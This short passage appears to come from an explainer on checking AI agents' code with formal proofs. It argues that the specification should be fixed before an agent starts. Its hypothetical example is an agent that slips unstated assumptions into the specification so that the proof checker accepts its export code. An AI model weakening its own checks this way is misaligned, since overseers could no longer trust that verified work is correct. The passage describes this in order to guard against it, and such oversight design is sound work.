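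The company should also finalize the specification before the agent starts. An agent that could edit it might add the assumptions that each customer's messages are stored together and that no customer has more than 1,000. Under those assumptions, and with an accurate lookup, the new export would provably match the old one, so the checker would accept the proof. If the agent instead has to ask for each new assumption, it must ask the manager whether any customer has more than 1,000 messages, which the manager can answer without knowing how to program.
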